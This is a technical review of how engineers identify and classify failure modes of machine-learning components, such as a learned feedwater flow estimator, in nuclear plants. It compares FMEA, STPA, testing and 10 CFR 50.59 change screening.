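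An error can stay inside its tolerance and last for weeks. Suppose the flow estimate is 0.4 percent low for six weeks, when the heat balance can tolerate 0.5 percent. If the engineers who set the tolerance allowed for a constant error of that size, nothing has failed. But they may have assumed that the errors scatter randomly around the true value, so that they mostly cancel over time. The average of *n* independent errors of typical size *σ* has a typical size of

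*σ / √n*

If the errors were independent, one estimate an hour for six weeks (*n* = 1,008) with *σ* = 0.4 percent would give an average with a standard error of *σ*/√*n*, or about 0.013 percent. Averaging does not shrink an error that is always in the same direction, so the average is still 0.4 percent low, about thirty times the error the engineers assumed. The plant's record of the energy its fuel has produced will also be 0.4 percent too low.

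The definition by Avižienis and colleagues fits this case awkwardly because it requires at least one incorrect output state, and no single estimate here is bad enough to count as one. A reviewer can still apply the definition by treating the six-week average as a separate output with its own tolerance.

A surprising output may be correct, like the fast-changing neutron signal during the deliberate start-ups at Purdue University's reactor. Surprise shows only that the observer expected something else, so it doesn't make the output a failure.

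A correct output can still be unfit for its purpose. An old flow transmitter may have smoothed out rapid fluctuations in feedwater flow. If a learned estimator reports those fluctuations accurately, a controller tuned for the smooth signal may keep moving the valve back and forth. The estimator has then failed by the function standard, because the plant needs a signal that its controller can use.

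Smith and colleagues give an example from aviation. A collision-avoidance system learns that banking left is a good way to avoid another aircraft, which is true in some situations. When two aircraft meet head-on, however, the rules of the air require both to bank right. Banking left is still the best action by the measure the developers used in training, but it could cause a collision.

The last hard case is a wrong output that the specification permits. Estimator A in the earlier comparison was 4 percent low with a pump out, but its average error was 0.204 percent. Its supplier would meet a specification that required an average error below 0.3 percent, and the controller would still open the valve too far. This is a failure, caused by a specification that limits the average error when the controller acts on one estimate at a time.

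The plant could instead narrow the estimator's function. If a procedure requires operators to disconnect the estimator whenever a pump is out of service, its accuracy in that state no longer matters. The relevant failure mode is then that the estimator continues to supply the controller while a pump is out of service.

### Cause, mode and effect

Reviewers who list failure modes can easily write down a cause or an effect instead, especially when the cause has a memorable name.

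| Cause | Mode at the component's output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution input: a pump is out of service, which never happened in the training data | Flow reads low by 3%, without alarm | True reactor power above its limit |
| Artefact: a noise-reduction network turns chance noise into a peak | Shows a vibration peak that the pump does not have | Operators shut down a healthy pump |
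| Hallucination: a language model produces a likely-looking number | Gives a torque value that the cited manual does not contain | A technician overtightens a bolt |

Separating a failure mode from its cause helps reviewers choose safeguards. Missing training data, a misleading correlation and a drifting input sensor can each make the flow read 3 percent low, and a second flow meter that can detect this error will detect it in all three cases. Engineers still need to know the cause to prevent the failure or estimate how often it will happen.

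Whether an anomalous output counts as a failure mode depends on where the reviewer draws the boundary of the item under analysis. The Nuclear Energy Agency explains that the effect of a failure at one level of a system becomes a failure mode at the next level up. "Flow reads low by 3 percent" is an effect for someone analysing the software inside the estimator, a failure mode for someone analysing the estimator, and a cause for someone analysing the heat balance. A table that mixes these boundaries will count some failures twice and miss others.

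"Hallucination" and "artefact" belong in the cause column, because they mean that the output came from the model and not from the plant or the record. They don't specify the direction or size of the error, which the effect often depends on. If an artefact makes a flow estimate too high, the plant loses some electricity output, but if it makes the estimate too low, the reactor can exceed its power limit.

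The Nuclear Energy Agency had the same problem with older equipment. It collected lists of failure modes from research institutes, regulators and companies, and found that some entries described only the effect on the function, such as "failure to actuate", while others included a cause, such as "frozen sensor". It calls the first kind functional and the second structural. "Artefact" is structural. Using it as a class would also break the agency's rule that classes at the same level should not overlap, because a false peak in a pressure signal is both an artefact and a reading that is too high.

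In the mode column, "statement that the cited record does not support" is better than "hallucination" because a reviewer can check it, for example by opening the manual and looking for the torque value. Most people understand "hallucination" faster, and a maintenance team that reads "artefact" knows to examine the model before taking the pump apart, but the team can get that information from the cause column.

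### What existing classifications leave out

The Nuclear Energy Agency built its taxonomy for probabilistic risk analysis, which calculates how often combinations of failures would damage a reactor core. The taxonomy separates fatal failures, in which a unit stops producing new output, from non-fatal failures, in which the unit keeps running but produces wrong output. It divides non-fatal failures by whether an observer could tell that something is wrong. The flow estimate that is 4 percent low is a non-fatal failure "with plausible behaviour", meaning that its results are wrong but not evidently so.

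The agency's more detailed lists fit learned components less well. For application software, the modes are a crash and an output that goes to 1, goes to 0, sticks, switches to the opposite state, arrives late or is random. A smooth 4 percent error in one plant state does not clearly match any of these. The closest entry is drift, which the agency lists for analogue hardware modules, describing its effect as non-significant or non-functional.

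That comment makes sense for protection systems, the taxonomy's subject, because their final output is a decision to act or not. If a system should trip the reactor when flow falls to 90 percent of normal, a reading that is 4 percent low causes a trip at about 94 percent, and one that is 4 percent high delays the trip until about 87 percent. Outside that range, the error doesn't affect the decision. A feedwater controller or a heat balance uses the number itself continuously, so a small error always has some effect. The agency warns that anyone applying its taxonomy to control systems will have to add to it.

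The taxonomy lets analysts treat the written requirements for a function as a possible location of a fault, separate from the hardware and the software, because operating experience shows that such faults are "not very unlikely". This category suits learned components well. For example, it would include a specification that overlooked operation with a pump out of service.

Smith and colleagues sort outputs into four "hazard contribution modes", based on whether the output is accurate and whether the component is performing as it did when its developers validated it. A car that accurately follows lane markings left over from before roadworks is an example of "expected and accurate", and the aircraft that banks left is an example of "unexpected and accurate".

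This covers correct outputs that cause harm, which a list of failure modes usually leaves out. The distinction between expected and unexpected modes also matters in practice, because Smith and colleagues think developers can largely prevent the expected ones, whereas handling the unexpected ones will depend more on detection and recovery during operation. But the four modes are very broad. "Unexpected with error" covers a flow estimate that is too high, too low or frozen, and an analyst can't work out the effect on the plant without knowing which. Neither a controller nor an operator can determine from the output whether it was expected. Smith and colleagues intend the modes to be used alongside a conventional failure analysis, which seems appropriate.

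*Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026), a conference paper on risk analysis by an MIT researcher, divides the possible faults of AI-based systems into five areas: prediction, detection, monitoring, system health and human factors. A prediction can be too high or too low. Detection can fail because the system does not notice a hazard, misclassifies it, or recognises it correctly but sends no alert. For example, a ship's system that mistakes an iceberg for floating debris may speed up instead of steering away.

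A reviewer could use the entries for prediction and detection almost unchanged because they describe outputs, but they do not cover a prediction that is frozen or late. Other entries mix failure modes with their effects. For example, "failure to maintain limits" in the monitoring area could be the effect of a prediction that was too low. Valiaveedu adds ten attributes of data and models, such as whether the data include rare events, but these mostly concern the causes of failures.

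In his abstract, he also proposes treating AI as a dependent failure mode, whereas existing practice assumes independence. The rest of the paper doesn't develop the idea, but the flow estimator shows why it could matter. Suppose a feedwater pump is out of service 0.1 percent of the time, and the estimator is badly wrong at exactly those times. An analyst who treats the two problems as independent multiplies 0.001 by 0.001 and concludes that they coincide one millionth of the time. They actually coincide 0.1 percent of the time, a thousand times more often.

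Valiaveedu is therefore right to question independence, but "dependent" is a poor name for a failure mode. The term describes how the estimator's failures relate to the state of the pump. The output reads low whether or not the failures are independent. A reviewer should record the dependence with the cause and include it in any probability calculation.

### A list of output-level modes

The following list combines the Nuclear Energy Agency's failure modes for analogue signals with those that learned components add. A person could check for each one at the component's output, given the true plant state or the relevant record.

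| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| No output, or output off scale | The flow display goes blank |
| Frozen | The estimate stays at 100% while the flow falls |
| Late | The estimate follows a real drop in flow 30 seconds afterwards |
| Reads high | Flow reads 4% above its true value |
| Reads low | Flow reads 4% below its true value |
| Unsteady | The estimate changes faster than the controller can use |
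| False or missing detail | A core power map shows a peak that is not there, or omits the dip around a dropped control rod |
| Wrong label | A classifier labels a worn bearing "normal", or a sound one "worn" |
| Unsupported statement | An assistant gives a value that the cited manual does not contain |
| False warning | The software marks a correct estimate as invalid |

"Reads high" and "reads low" have separate rows because their effects usually differ. Each entry also needs the plant states in which the mode can occur, the size and duration of the error, and whether an alarm accompanies it. It should also record whether every user of the output receives the same wrong value, a detail from Avižienis and colleagues that is easy to forget. If the controller receives a low flow while the operators' screen shows the correct one, the operators may look for the problem in the valve.

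For the flow estimator, a complete entry might read: "Flow reads up to 4 percent low at the controller and on the operators' screen, without triggering an alarm, for as long as a feedwater pump is out of service."

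## Methods for finding the failure modes in advance

Engineers who know that the flow estimator reads low with a pump out of service can record that quickly, but discovering it before anyone installs the estimator is hard. Nuclear engineers usually start with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists how each item can fail, why, with what effect, and how people would notice. *Research Information Letter 1002*, which NRC staff wrote more than a decade ago, describes FMEA as the only failure mode analysis method that the agency's rules and guidance required or endorsed.

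### Filling in an FMEA

A review team works through an FMEA in roughly this order.

1. Choose the item, draw its boundary and state its function.
2. List the ways in which its output could be wrong.
3. Give the possible causes of each one.
4. Follow the effects outwards, from the component to the system it serves and then to the plant.
5. Record how a person or a device would detect the failure.
6. Rate the row and decide what to change.

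Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, describe how carmakers do the rating. The team scores severity *S*, occurrence *O* and detection *D*, and multiplies them to get a risk priority number:

*RPN = S × O × D*

Teams commonly use scores from 1 to 10, and a high *D* means the failure is hard to detect. Suppose a plant connects the flow estimator to its feedwater controller. The ratings below are illustrative.

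| Column | Hardware fault | Anomalous output |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | No output | Flow reads up to 4% low |
| Cause | The estimator's power supply fails | The training records contain no operation with a pump out of service |
| Effect on the controller | Rejects the signal and holds the valve still | Opens the valve too far |
| Effect on the plant | Operators control the valve by hand | The steam generator level rises until the level correction or an operator compensates |
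| Detection | Immediate alarm | No alarm, and a test at full power finds nothing wrong |
| Severity | 4 | 5 |
| Occurrence | 2, from the manufacturer's failure records | Unknown |
| Detection rating | 1 | 9 |
| Risk priority number | 8 | Between 45 and 450 |

The hardware fault is routine to analyze because the power supply is on the parts list and its manufacturer knows roughly how often such supplies fail. The anomalous output has no comparable record, because the estimator doesn't wear out but instead fails every time a pump goes out of service. Without an occurrence rating, the team can't tell whether the priority number should put the anomalous output near the bottom of its list or at the top.

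The plant could use its pump outage records to rate the row, but only if someone already knew that pump outages cause the error. The cause column is the harder one to fill in, because no parts list contains "operation with a pump out of service" or any other plant state missing from the training data.

The effect columns are still easy to fill in. Engineers can assume that the model's estimate is 2, 5 or 10 percent low, without specifying a cause, and use a plant simulator to find the error at which the steam generator level reaches a trip limit. The people testing the model then know what size of error to look for.

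### The NRC's finding on software FMEA

In 2008 the NRC's commissioners told staff to report on progress in identifying the failure modes of digital systems. The staff consulted experts in 2010 and reviewed more than 150 documents. They found six methods of applying FMEA to software, all adapted from methods for hardware, and saw no sound technical basis for requiring any of them in licence applications.

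One problem with a detailed software FMEA is the amount of work. Analysts suppose that each variable and algorithm goes wrong, and trace the consequences through the code to the output. Goddard, who described this version, told NRC staff that it was "becoming moot" because of the labour involved. A network with 10,000 parameters would need 20,000 rows just to cover each parameter being too high or too low. None of those rows would describe the pump-out error, because every parameter in that case has the value that training gave it.

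The staff's finding applies only to using FMEA to help establish that a complex digital safety system is safe, and the agency accepts FMEA as evidence for hardware. The staff also mention that KAERI, a Korean research institute, applied software FMEA to one small, critical module and found a defect that testing and formal verification could not find. KAERI did not claim that the method would scale to larger systems.

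Goddard had a more modest purpose for software FMEA, and it suits a learned component better. He wanted the analysis to show that the rest of the system catches a failure, whatever its cause, and responds safely. A team can do that for the flow estimator without knowing anything about its training, by assuming a low reading and checking what the controller does.

### Whether FMEA suits learned models

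In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA and related techniques do not suit AI. They come from hardware engineering, where people know what each part should do and have measured how often it fails at random. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure until someone changes the design. Machine learning adds to the mismatch because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also objects that FMEA concentrates on individual parts and so misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

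The pump-out error supports the argument about systematic failures. If the plant calculated a mean time between failures for its estimator, it would be measuring how often its pumps go out of service. Khlaaf also argues that machine learning models behave non-deterministically, but this applies less to a model with frozen parameters.

Khlaaf would still use FMEA for component defects, but as part of a wider assessment that starts from an operational design domain. This term comes from automated driving and means a written description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. For the flow estimator, the domain might be 80 to 100 percent power with every feedwater pump running.

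Schmitt and colleagues, most of whom work for the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics, keep the FMEA table but use it to analyse the development process instead of the finished model. Their ML FMEA divides that process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the model in use, and lists what could go wrong at each step and how to prevent it. For example, the training set could be incomplete, so they suggest collecting data from a wide variety of situations, including rare events. For data requests, they advise developers to consult domain experts.

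This avoids part of Khlaaf's objection, because a team can list the ways of doing a step badly without needing random failure rates. It could also have prevented the pump-out error. A developer who asked the plant's operators which pump arrangements occur would have learned about the missing one before training began.

Schmitt and colleagues recommend automated checks that detect and handle outliers and other anomalies in the data, but these checks need care. At a plant where a pump was out of service for 17 hours in two years, those hours might look like outliers, and a poorly designed check would delete the records that the estimator most needed. A process FMEA also doesn't identify the effects on the plant. "Incomplete training data" can lead to an incorrect model, but a reviewer still has to find out whether the flow will read high or low and what the valve will do.

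In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) extend FMEA beyond the model. Their AI-FMEA covers failures at four levels: technical components, the loop in which the system operates, the behaviour of AI agents, and the network and its governance. For each failure mode, it lists typical causes, the signals that reveal it and the controls that limit it. Much of it concerns agents that use software tools, so entries such as unauthorised actions and corrupted memory have little relevance to a flow estimator.

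The most relevant entry is "distribution/concept drift", where the inputs or their relation to the right answer have changed since training. One suggested signal is a rising error on sentinel cases, which are test cases that engineers run repeatedly. For a frozen estimator, these cases must include fresh measurements of the true flow, because replaying the same stored readings against the same stored answers will always give the same error, even if the plant has changed. Drift also belongs in the cause column, so the reviewer must still add "flow reads low" or "flow reads high" as the mode.

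The two sides hold similar views. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim means nothing without a definition of failure, an operational envelope and documented evidence, and their envelope is much like Khlaaf's operational design domain. Khlaaf is right that an FMEA of a network's parts will not find the errors that matter most, but an FMEA of the training process or of the estimator's output does not depend on those parts.

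### STPA on a feedwater controller

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works back from an accident to its possible causes. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. *Application of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in Nuclear Instrumentation and Control systems* (Kothalawala, 2023) uses the method on a system that controls the water level in a reactor vessel. A simplified analysis of a steam generator with the learned flow estimator installed could run as follows.

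The first step is to identify the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The losses are damage to the fuel, damage to the turbine and lost electricity production. The hazardous states are too little water in the steam generator to carry heat away from the reactor, and so much that water enters the steam line.

In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of the control structure, showing who or what controls what. Operators set the desired level and can take over by hand. The controller sends commands to the feedwater valve, which changes the flow into the steam generator. The feedback consists of the measured level, the measured steam flow and the estimated feedwater flow. The diagram also shows the pressures, temperatures and pump speeds that the estimator uses to calculate the feedwater flow.

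**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider four ways it could lead to a hazard. The command here is "open the feedwater valve further".

| Kind | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not open the valve further although the level is low and falling |
| Provided | The controller opens the valve further although feedwater flow already matches steam flow and the level is at its set value |
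| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller opens the valve too long after steam flow has risen |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller goes on opening the valve after the level has recovered |

**Step 4: loss scenarios.** The analysts now look for reasons the controller might open the valve needlessly. A level transmitter might have failed and read low, which an FMEA would also find. The flow estimate might be low even though every sensor and processor works, because a pump is out of service and the training data never included that state. Or an operator might have switched the controller back to automatic after a pump stopped, following a procedure that nobody had updated for the new estimator. The analysts also consider cases where the controller sends the right command but the valve sticks.

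STPA catches the wrong estimate because analysts start with a valve that opens when it should not and look for any cause, even one that involves no broken part. NRC staff warned in their letter that a safety system's performance can degrade through unintended interactions while all its components work, and that FMEA is not enough to find the conditions under which this happens.

Analysts can then turn each unsafe control action into a requirement, using templates from Thomas such as "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E". In this case, the controller must not open the valve further when the true flow already matches the steam flow and the level is at its set value. This requirement exposes a design problem, because the controller receives only an estimate of the true flow. The designers must therefore give it another way to detect when the estimate is wrong, or stop it from using the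 estimate when a pump is out.

STPA does not supply the knowledge needed to write the scenario. Any analyst can write "the estimate is too low although nothing has failed", but adding "when a pump is out of service" requires someone who knows what the training records contain. The 4 percent figure can only come from a test.

### Nuclear trials of STPA and HAZCADS

*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) compared STPA with an existing analysis of a backup cooling system for spent fuel at the Loviisa plant in Finland. The existing FMEA covered 27 components and 40 failure modes, and STPA could identify all 40. STPA also gave more detail on human error. The plant's risk model had one probability for operators failing to recognise that they needed the system or failing to operate it, while STPA produced separate scenarios, such as an operator following the wrong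 procedure and connecting the pump to an empty tank.

Even so, Koivisto concluded that STPA seemed to offer little benefit for the added time. That result should not count heavily against using STPA on learned components, because the Loviisa system has no automatic control. Operators turn on the pump and set the valves themselves, so the trial did not test whether STPA finds wrong software outputs. The experts Koivisto spoke to valued the control diagram most because it condensed many documents into one picture that people from different disciplines could discuss.

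*Applying H-STPA on a nuclear I&C system* (2026), a trial on feedwater control, is closer to the case here. It uses an extension of STPA that looks at why people act as they do. Interviews with experienced operators at a Finnish plant about two manual control actions produced 15 additional loss scenarios. This suggests that analysts working only from drawings miss much of what operators know, though the count does not show how many of the scenarios could really happen or how serious they would be.

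STPA has no built-in way to rank the long lists of scenarios it produces, and an existing plant can't be redesigned to address them all. *Applying Priority-Informed STPA to a Nuclear I&C System* adds risk priority numbers to the method, using a case supplied by the Finnish utility TVO. *Integrating STPA to NPP Systems Engineering Processes* (2025) also recommends ranking scenarios by risk. But a risk priority number again requires an occurrence rating, which nobody can supply for a learned component.

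EPRI began testing hazard analysis methods because, according to the NRC letter, plants were seeing unexpected behaviour from digital systems even after extensive FMEAs. Its method, Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS), combines STPA with the plant's probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts take the unsafe control actions from STPA and find where they belong in the assessment's fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine.

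One way to rank unsafe actions is to assume, for each in turn, that it always happens, and recalculate the plant's risk. Suppose the calculated frequency of core damage is 1 in 100,000 years. If it rises to 1.1 in 100,000 years for one action and 8 in 100,000 years for another, the second needs much stronger protection. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require an estimate of how often the learned component will fail.

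The ranking is only as good as the risk assessment behind it. Traditional assessments model failed pumps and valves in detail but usually leave out failures of digital controls, so analysts may have to add them. An assessment of core damage also gives little weight to an error that runs the reactor at 101 percent power for six weeks without causing an accident. Analysts have applied HAZCADS to the emergency core cooling of a generic boiling water reactor, for small coolant leaks and general transients, and identified unsafe control actions that a cyber attack might cause. This shows that the procedure works on a complicated nuclear system, but not how many real failures it would miss or how well it handles learned components.

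### What testing adds

FMEA and STPA identify suspected failure modes, and tests quantify them. Tests can also find errors that no analyst suspected. Pan and colleagues advise developers to test representative conditions first and then probe the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe, because random tests may rarely reach those boundaries.

For the flow estimator, the boundary cases include the lowest power at which the plant will use it, every pump arrangement, and sensors at the edge of their calibration. One test per case is not enough. In the fuel temperature experiment by Chen and colleagues, about 73 percent of the network's answers were right in the range left out of its training data. If a tester picked five points at random in that range, there would be about a 21 percent chance that all of them passed (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21).

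Simulated transients let engineers test events that they would not cause deliberately in a real plant, such as a sudden pump trip at full power. The simulator also provides the true flow at every moment, so engineers can compare it with the estimate. They should connect the estimator to a simulated controller, because in the plant the estimate moves the valve, which changes the flow and therefore the next sensor readings. A test that only replays recorded readings leaves out this feedback. If the simulator's developers simplified the way two pumps share the flow, and the estimator learned from the same simulator, the estimator could pass the test even though both are wrong.

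Testers can also disturb the inputs. Random noise rarely combines small sensor errors in the most harmful way, as the earlier example with twenty inputs showed. A tester with access to the model can instead calculate how each input affects the output, shift each one in its harmful direction at the same time, and measure the result. The tester should then check whether anything in the plant could cause those sensor errors together.

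### Why nobody can show that the list is complete

The NRC staff merged eleven sets of failure modes for digital systems into one generic set of nine. They thought the merged set could help people design systems and diagnose faults, but might not help anyone determine how safe a system is, because a particular system could fail in a way that isn't on the list. One of their experts, Michael Holloway, told them that with any moderately complex system "you can never be sure that you've got a comprehensive set".

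A very coarse list of failure modes can be complete but nearly useless for deciding what to test. For example, a team could classify every number from the estimator as absent, too high, too low, late or acceptable. NRC staff made the same complaint about companies in other industries that use only two or three generic modes. A useful entry specifies the plant state and the size of the error, but the number of possible entries then grows very quickly.

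Ten conditions that can each be true or false, such as "pump A is out" and "the turbine bypass is open", make 1,024 combinations. Six carefully chosen tests can cover all four true-or-false settings of every pair of conditions. But sets of three conditions have 960 possible settings in total, and each test covers 120, so six tests cover at most 720 and miss at least a quarter. An estimator that goes wrong only when one pump is out, the bypass is open and a feedwater heater is off could pass all six. Pressures, temperatures and speeds also vary continuously within each combination.

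If engineers restrict the estimator to pump arrangements they have tested, they no longer need to list everything that could go wrong in untested ones. They still need a reliable way to recognise when the plant has left the tested arrangements, and they can't assume that the estimator is always right within them.

### Which method finds which anomalous output

| Anomalous output | Method most likely to find it in advance |
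|---|---|
| Missing, frozen or off-scale output from a hardware fault | FMEA of the component |
| High or low reading in a plant state absent from training | FMEA of data collection, followed by tests in that state |
| Wrong reading caused by a misleading correlation | Simulated transients that break the correlation, such as sending steam past the turbine |
| Large change after small sensor errors | Tests that shift the inputs together in the harmful direction |
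| False peak, or a missing dip around a dropped control rod | Tests on simulated cores where the true power distribution is known |
| Accurate reading that makes the controller move the valve back and forth | STPA, then a simulation that includes the controller |
| Wrong reading that an operator acts on | STPA with operator interviews |
| Statement that the cited record does not support | Tests with questions that the records do not answer |

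STPA is a sensible place to start because it identifies the outputs that could cause harm. The team can then use an FMEA of the training process to identify plant states the developers may have neglected, and run tests to measure the estimator's errors in those states. With these results, the team can complete the FMEA of the estimator's output.

If the plant retrains its estimator after a refuelling, most of the STPA still applies, because the valve, the controller and the hazards are the same. But the team must repeat the tests, because Pan and colleagues require evidence for the exact configuration in use.

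## Screening a change: is a design function adversely affected?

After listing how the flow estimator can fail, engineers must decide how much review its installation needs. Under 10 CFR 50.59, they first screen the change by asking whether it could adversely affect a design function described in the safety analysis report. Each of these functions meets a regulatory requirement, is credited in the safety analyses, supports another such function, or is one whose loss would start a transient. Feedwater control is of the last kind, because losing it can trip the reactor.

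A change that could harm a design function "screens in", which means it goes on to the evaluation and its eight criteria, but not necessarily to the regulator. Any other change "screens out". In an example from NEI, new digital controls for two feedwater pumps screen in, then pass or fail one of the criteria depending on how likely the engineers judge a software failure to be.

Screening out a change doesn't show that it is safe. At a May 2020 meeting recorded in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020), Eric Benner, then an NRC division director, called the rule "strictly a test" of whether a plant can make a change without NRC review. The plant must design and test the equipment properly either way.

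### The guidance in force

NEI's guidance for digital equipment is Appendix D to NEI 96-07, its general guide on the rule. The text described here dates from February 2020. NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2021) endorses a May 2020 version with some clarifications, including one about screening changes that slow operators down. The screening advice is probably the same in both versions, because NRC staff told the advisory committee that the late negotiations concerned the "different result" criterion, which is part of the evaluation. The NRC guidance also lets licensees use the older 2002 guidance instead, but does not endorse combining parts of it with parts of the May text.

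The NRC's 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would not change the screening question. It would allow quantitative risk results in the evaluation. Licensees that adopt an acceptable programme for checking their models could also change the calculation methods behind their safety analyses with less NRC review.

### New software is not adverse by itself

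According to NEI, no regulation requires engineers to automatically classify a digital change as adverse. This applies to installing software for the first time, replacing one program with another, and swapping knobs for a touch screen. It also applies to using a processor to calculate a value or generate a control signal that analogue parts used to produce, which is what a learned flow estimator or controller does.

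Engineers must still look for adverse effects, because software may make equipment slightly more likely to fail. In a redundant safety system, it also makes all the channels slightly more likely to fail together. NEI therefore regards most digital changes to redundant safety systems as adverse, unless the design rules out a common software failure or the change is "relatively simple".

Some adverse effects come from how a device processes its signal. NEI's examples are adding or removing a dead-band (a range of small changes that the equipment ignores) and replacing instantaneous readings with time-averaged ones. Engineers could easily overlook averaging in a learned component. An estimator that calculates the present flow from the last five minutes of sensor readings may smooth the signal even though nobody designed it to.

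Combining equipment can also be adverse. In one of NEI's examples, a plant gives each of two feedwater control systems its own digital device, and combining parts within each device has no adverse effect. Using a single device for both systems would be adverse because one failure would disable both. Combining functions is acceptable when it doesn't change the outcome of a failure. NEI describes a room with separate controllers for temperature and for an air damper, where losing either one already means losing control of the room's temperature, so using a single device for both adds no new loss.

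A flow estimator can combine functions even if no one installs a shared controller. Suppose the estimator uses the steam flow reading as an input, and the feedwater controller compares the estimate with that same reading. A drifting steam flow sensor would then distort both sides of the comparison, whereas it would distort only one if feedwater flow came from a separate meter. Reviewers should therefore trace each of the estimator's inputs and find out what else uses it.

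### Digital transmitters and identical feedwater controllers

In NEI's Example 4-1, a plant replaces the analogue transmitters that send measurements to the redundant channels of the engineered safety features actuation system, which starts the emergency cooling. The new transmitters are microprocessor-based but feed the same 4 to 20 milliamp circuits. NEI concludes that the change is not adverse.

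In Example 4-2, the plant replaces two analogue feedwater control systems with digital ones running identical software. This change is adverse because a software defect could now disable both systems at once.

The screen tests whether a change could make equipment worse at its design function. The transmitters pass, even though they serve a safety system, because they are simple enough for engineers to show that the change does not introduce a common software failure. Engineers can't make that argument for the feedwater controllers, which NEI doesn't consider relatively simple, so the controllers don't pass even though they don't serve a safety system.

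Two learned flow estimators with identical parameters, one for each feedwater controller, would resemble Example 4-2. NEI says that using different software in each channel avoids an adverse finding for common software failure, but two different networks trained on the same records may still err on the same inputs.

NEI warns that each example illustrates only one aspect of a change. A supplier can't cite Example 4-1 as proof that its smart sensor screens out, because another aspect of the same change might be adverse.

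### Could a learned component be "relatively simple"?

NEI lists considerations that help engineers decide whether a relatively simple change is not adverse. There is no passing score, and a change that fails some of them isn't automatically adverse. But if a component fails most of them, engineers need other evidence that it won't weaken the design function.

The first is limited scope, as when a new transmitter drives an existing circuit. A flow estimator could send its result through the old flow meter's circuit and leave everything downstream unchanged, but it would need connections to perhaps twenty sensors that the old meter didn't use. A camera that reads a dial gauge is a better example of limited scope, because the plant can leave the gauge and its piping untouched.

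NEI's example of a simple internal architecture is a device that acquires one input, sets one output and runs some simple diagnostic checks. A typical neural network would not satisfy this consideration, because its output depends on thousands of learned parameters. A supplier could still call a small network simple, since it may need only a page of code, most of it multiplication and addition. A formula that would satisfy the consideration is a straight line with one input and two fitted numbers.

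Limited functionality is easier to achieve. An estimator that produces one flow value does no more than the meter it replaces. A plant that wants to keep the screening simple should buy additional functions, such as diagnosing pump faults or recommending valve positions, separately or leave them out.

The component must also be comprehensively testable, though NEI does not require a test of every combination. Engineers can test a pressure transmitter at a few dozen pressures and several temperatures, and its physics gives them good reason to trust the values in between. A network with twenty inputs at ten levels each has 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years to test at a million per second. Most of those combinations can't occur in a real plant, but engineers have no physical law to predict how the network behaves between two tests. A plant could come close to comprehensive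 testing by restricting a small network to a few pump arrangements and a narrow power range.

A developer can control the quality of the design process, and can record where the training data came from, which plant states they cover, and who checked them. When engineers judge the likelihood of software failure, NEI allows strengths in one area to compensate for weaknesses in another, such as thorough testing for a lack of operating experience. But a well-documented training process can't compensate for a plant state that nobody tested.

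NEI also asks whether the old device's failures cover any single failure of the new one. A flow estimator shares some failures with a flow meter, which can also read high, read low, freeze or go blank. But an old meter doesn't usually start reading low because a pump has stopped. If the estimator does, the wrong reading arrives just when the plant has less pumping capacity, and the existing analysis may not have considered the two together. For the screen, it is enough that engineers can't assume the old failures cover this one. The evaluation determines whether the combination gives a different result.

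The last consideration is extensive, applicable operating history. Example 4-1 relies heavily on it, because the transmitters had already proved reliable in similar applications. Commercial plants have very little experience with learned sensors, and experience at one plant may not apply to another, because two plants could train the same product on their own records and end up with different functions. Ten thousand hours at full power would also reveal little about how either function behaves with a pump out of service.

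A learned component can therefore often meet the considerations on scope and functionality, and a careful developer can meet the one on design quality. The others are much harder to meet, and they are the ones that would give engineers confidence in the component under conditions they have not yet seen. Few learned components that feed a controller or a safety system could justifiably screen out as relatively simple today.

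### Screening an advisory display

A display that only advises people can still screen in. The NRC notes that the general guide, published in 2000, would automatically screen in changes to the interface between people and equipment. Appendix D instead lets engineers judge each change, and the NRC accepts this. NRC reviewers had earlier wanted the matter settled in the general guidance, because interface questions are not unique to digital equipment.

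The interface screen begins with a human factors evaluation, which examines how a change affects the people who use the equipment. These people can include technicians and maintenance staff as well as control room operators. Engineers first identify which of four tasks the change involves: monitoring the plant, assessing the situation, planning a response, and carrying it out. They then ask whether the change makes any of those tasks harder.

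NEI lists five examples of effects on people that make a change adverse:

- a greater chance of operating the equipment wrongly
- more difficulty in evaluating conditions
- more difficulty in performing an action
- a longer time to respond
- "creation of new potential failure modes"

Suppose a plant keeps all its existing meters and alarms and adds a screen that shows a machine-learning model's diagnosis, such as "pump B bearing wear", with a recommended action. The screen involves monitoring, assessment and planning, but operators still carry out the response with the old controls. The screen also creates a new failure mode, because it can display a wrong diagnosis and a panel of meters can't.

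NEI's list covers effects that harm a design function, so the engineers must connect a wrong diagnosis to a human action assumed in the safety analysis report. The possibility of a wrong diagnosis is not enough by itself, because every diagnostic display would then screen in. If operators are assumed to recognise a failing pump and start another, a display that labels the failing pump "normal" could delay them, and the change is adverse. If the display covers only equipment that no design function depends on, the change may screen out.

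Even if operators can always check the meters, a reviewer should consider whether they will do so less often with a diagnosis in front of them. In another pair of examples, NEI considers a plant that replaces analogue instruments for a redundant safety system with two flat-panel displays. The change is not adverse if the panels have a fixed layout that matches the old one, but it is adverse if operators can customise them, because they might choose not to display an important reading. NEI therefore considers how operators might use a display, even when all the information is available.

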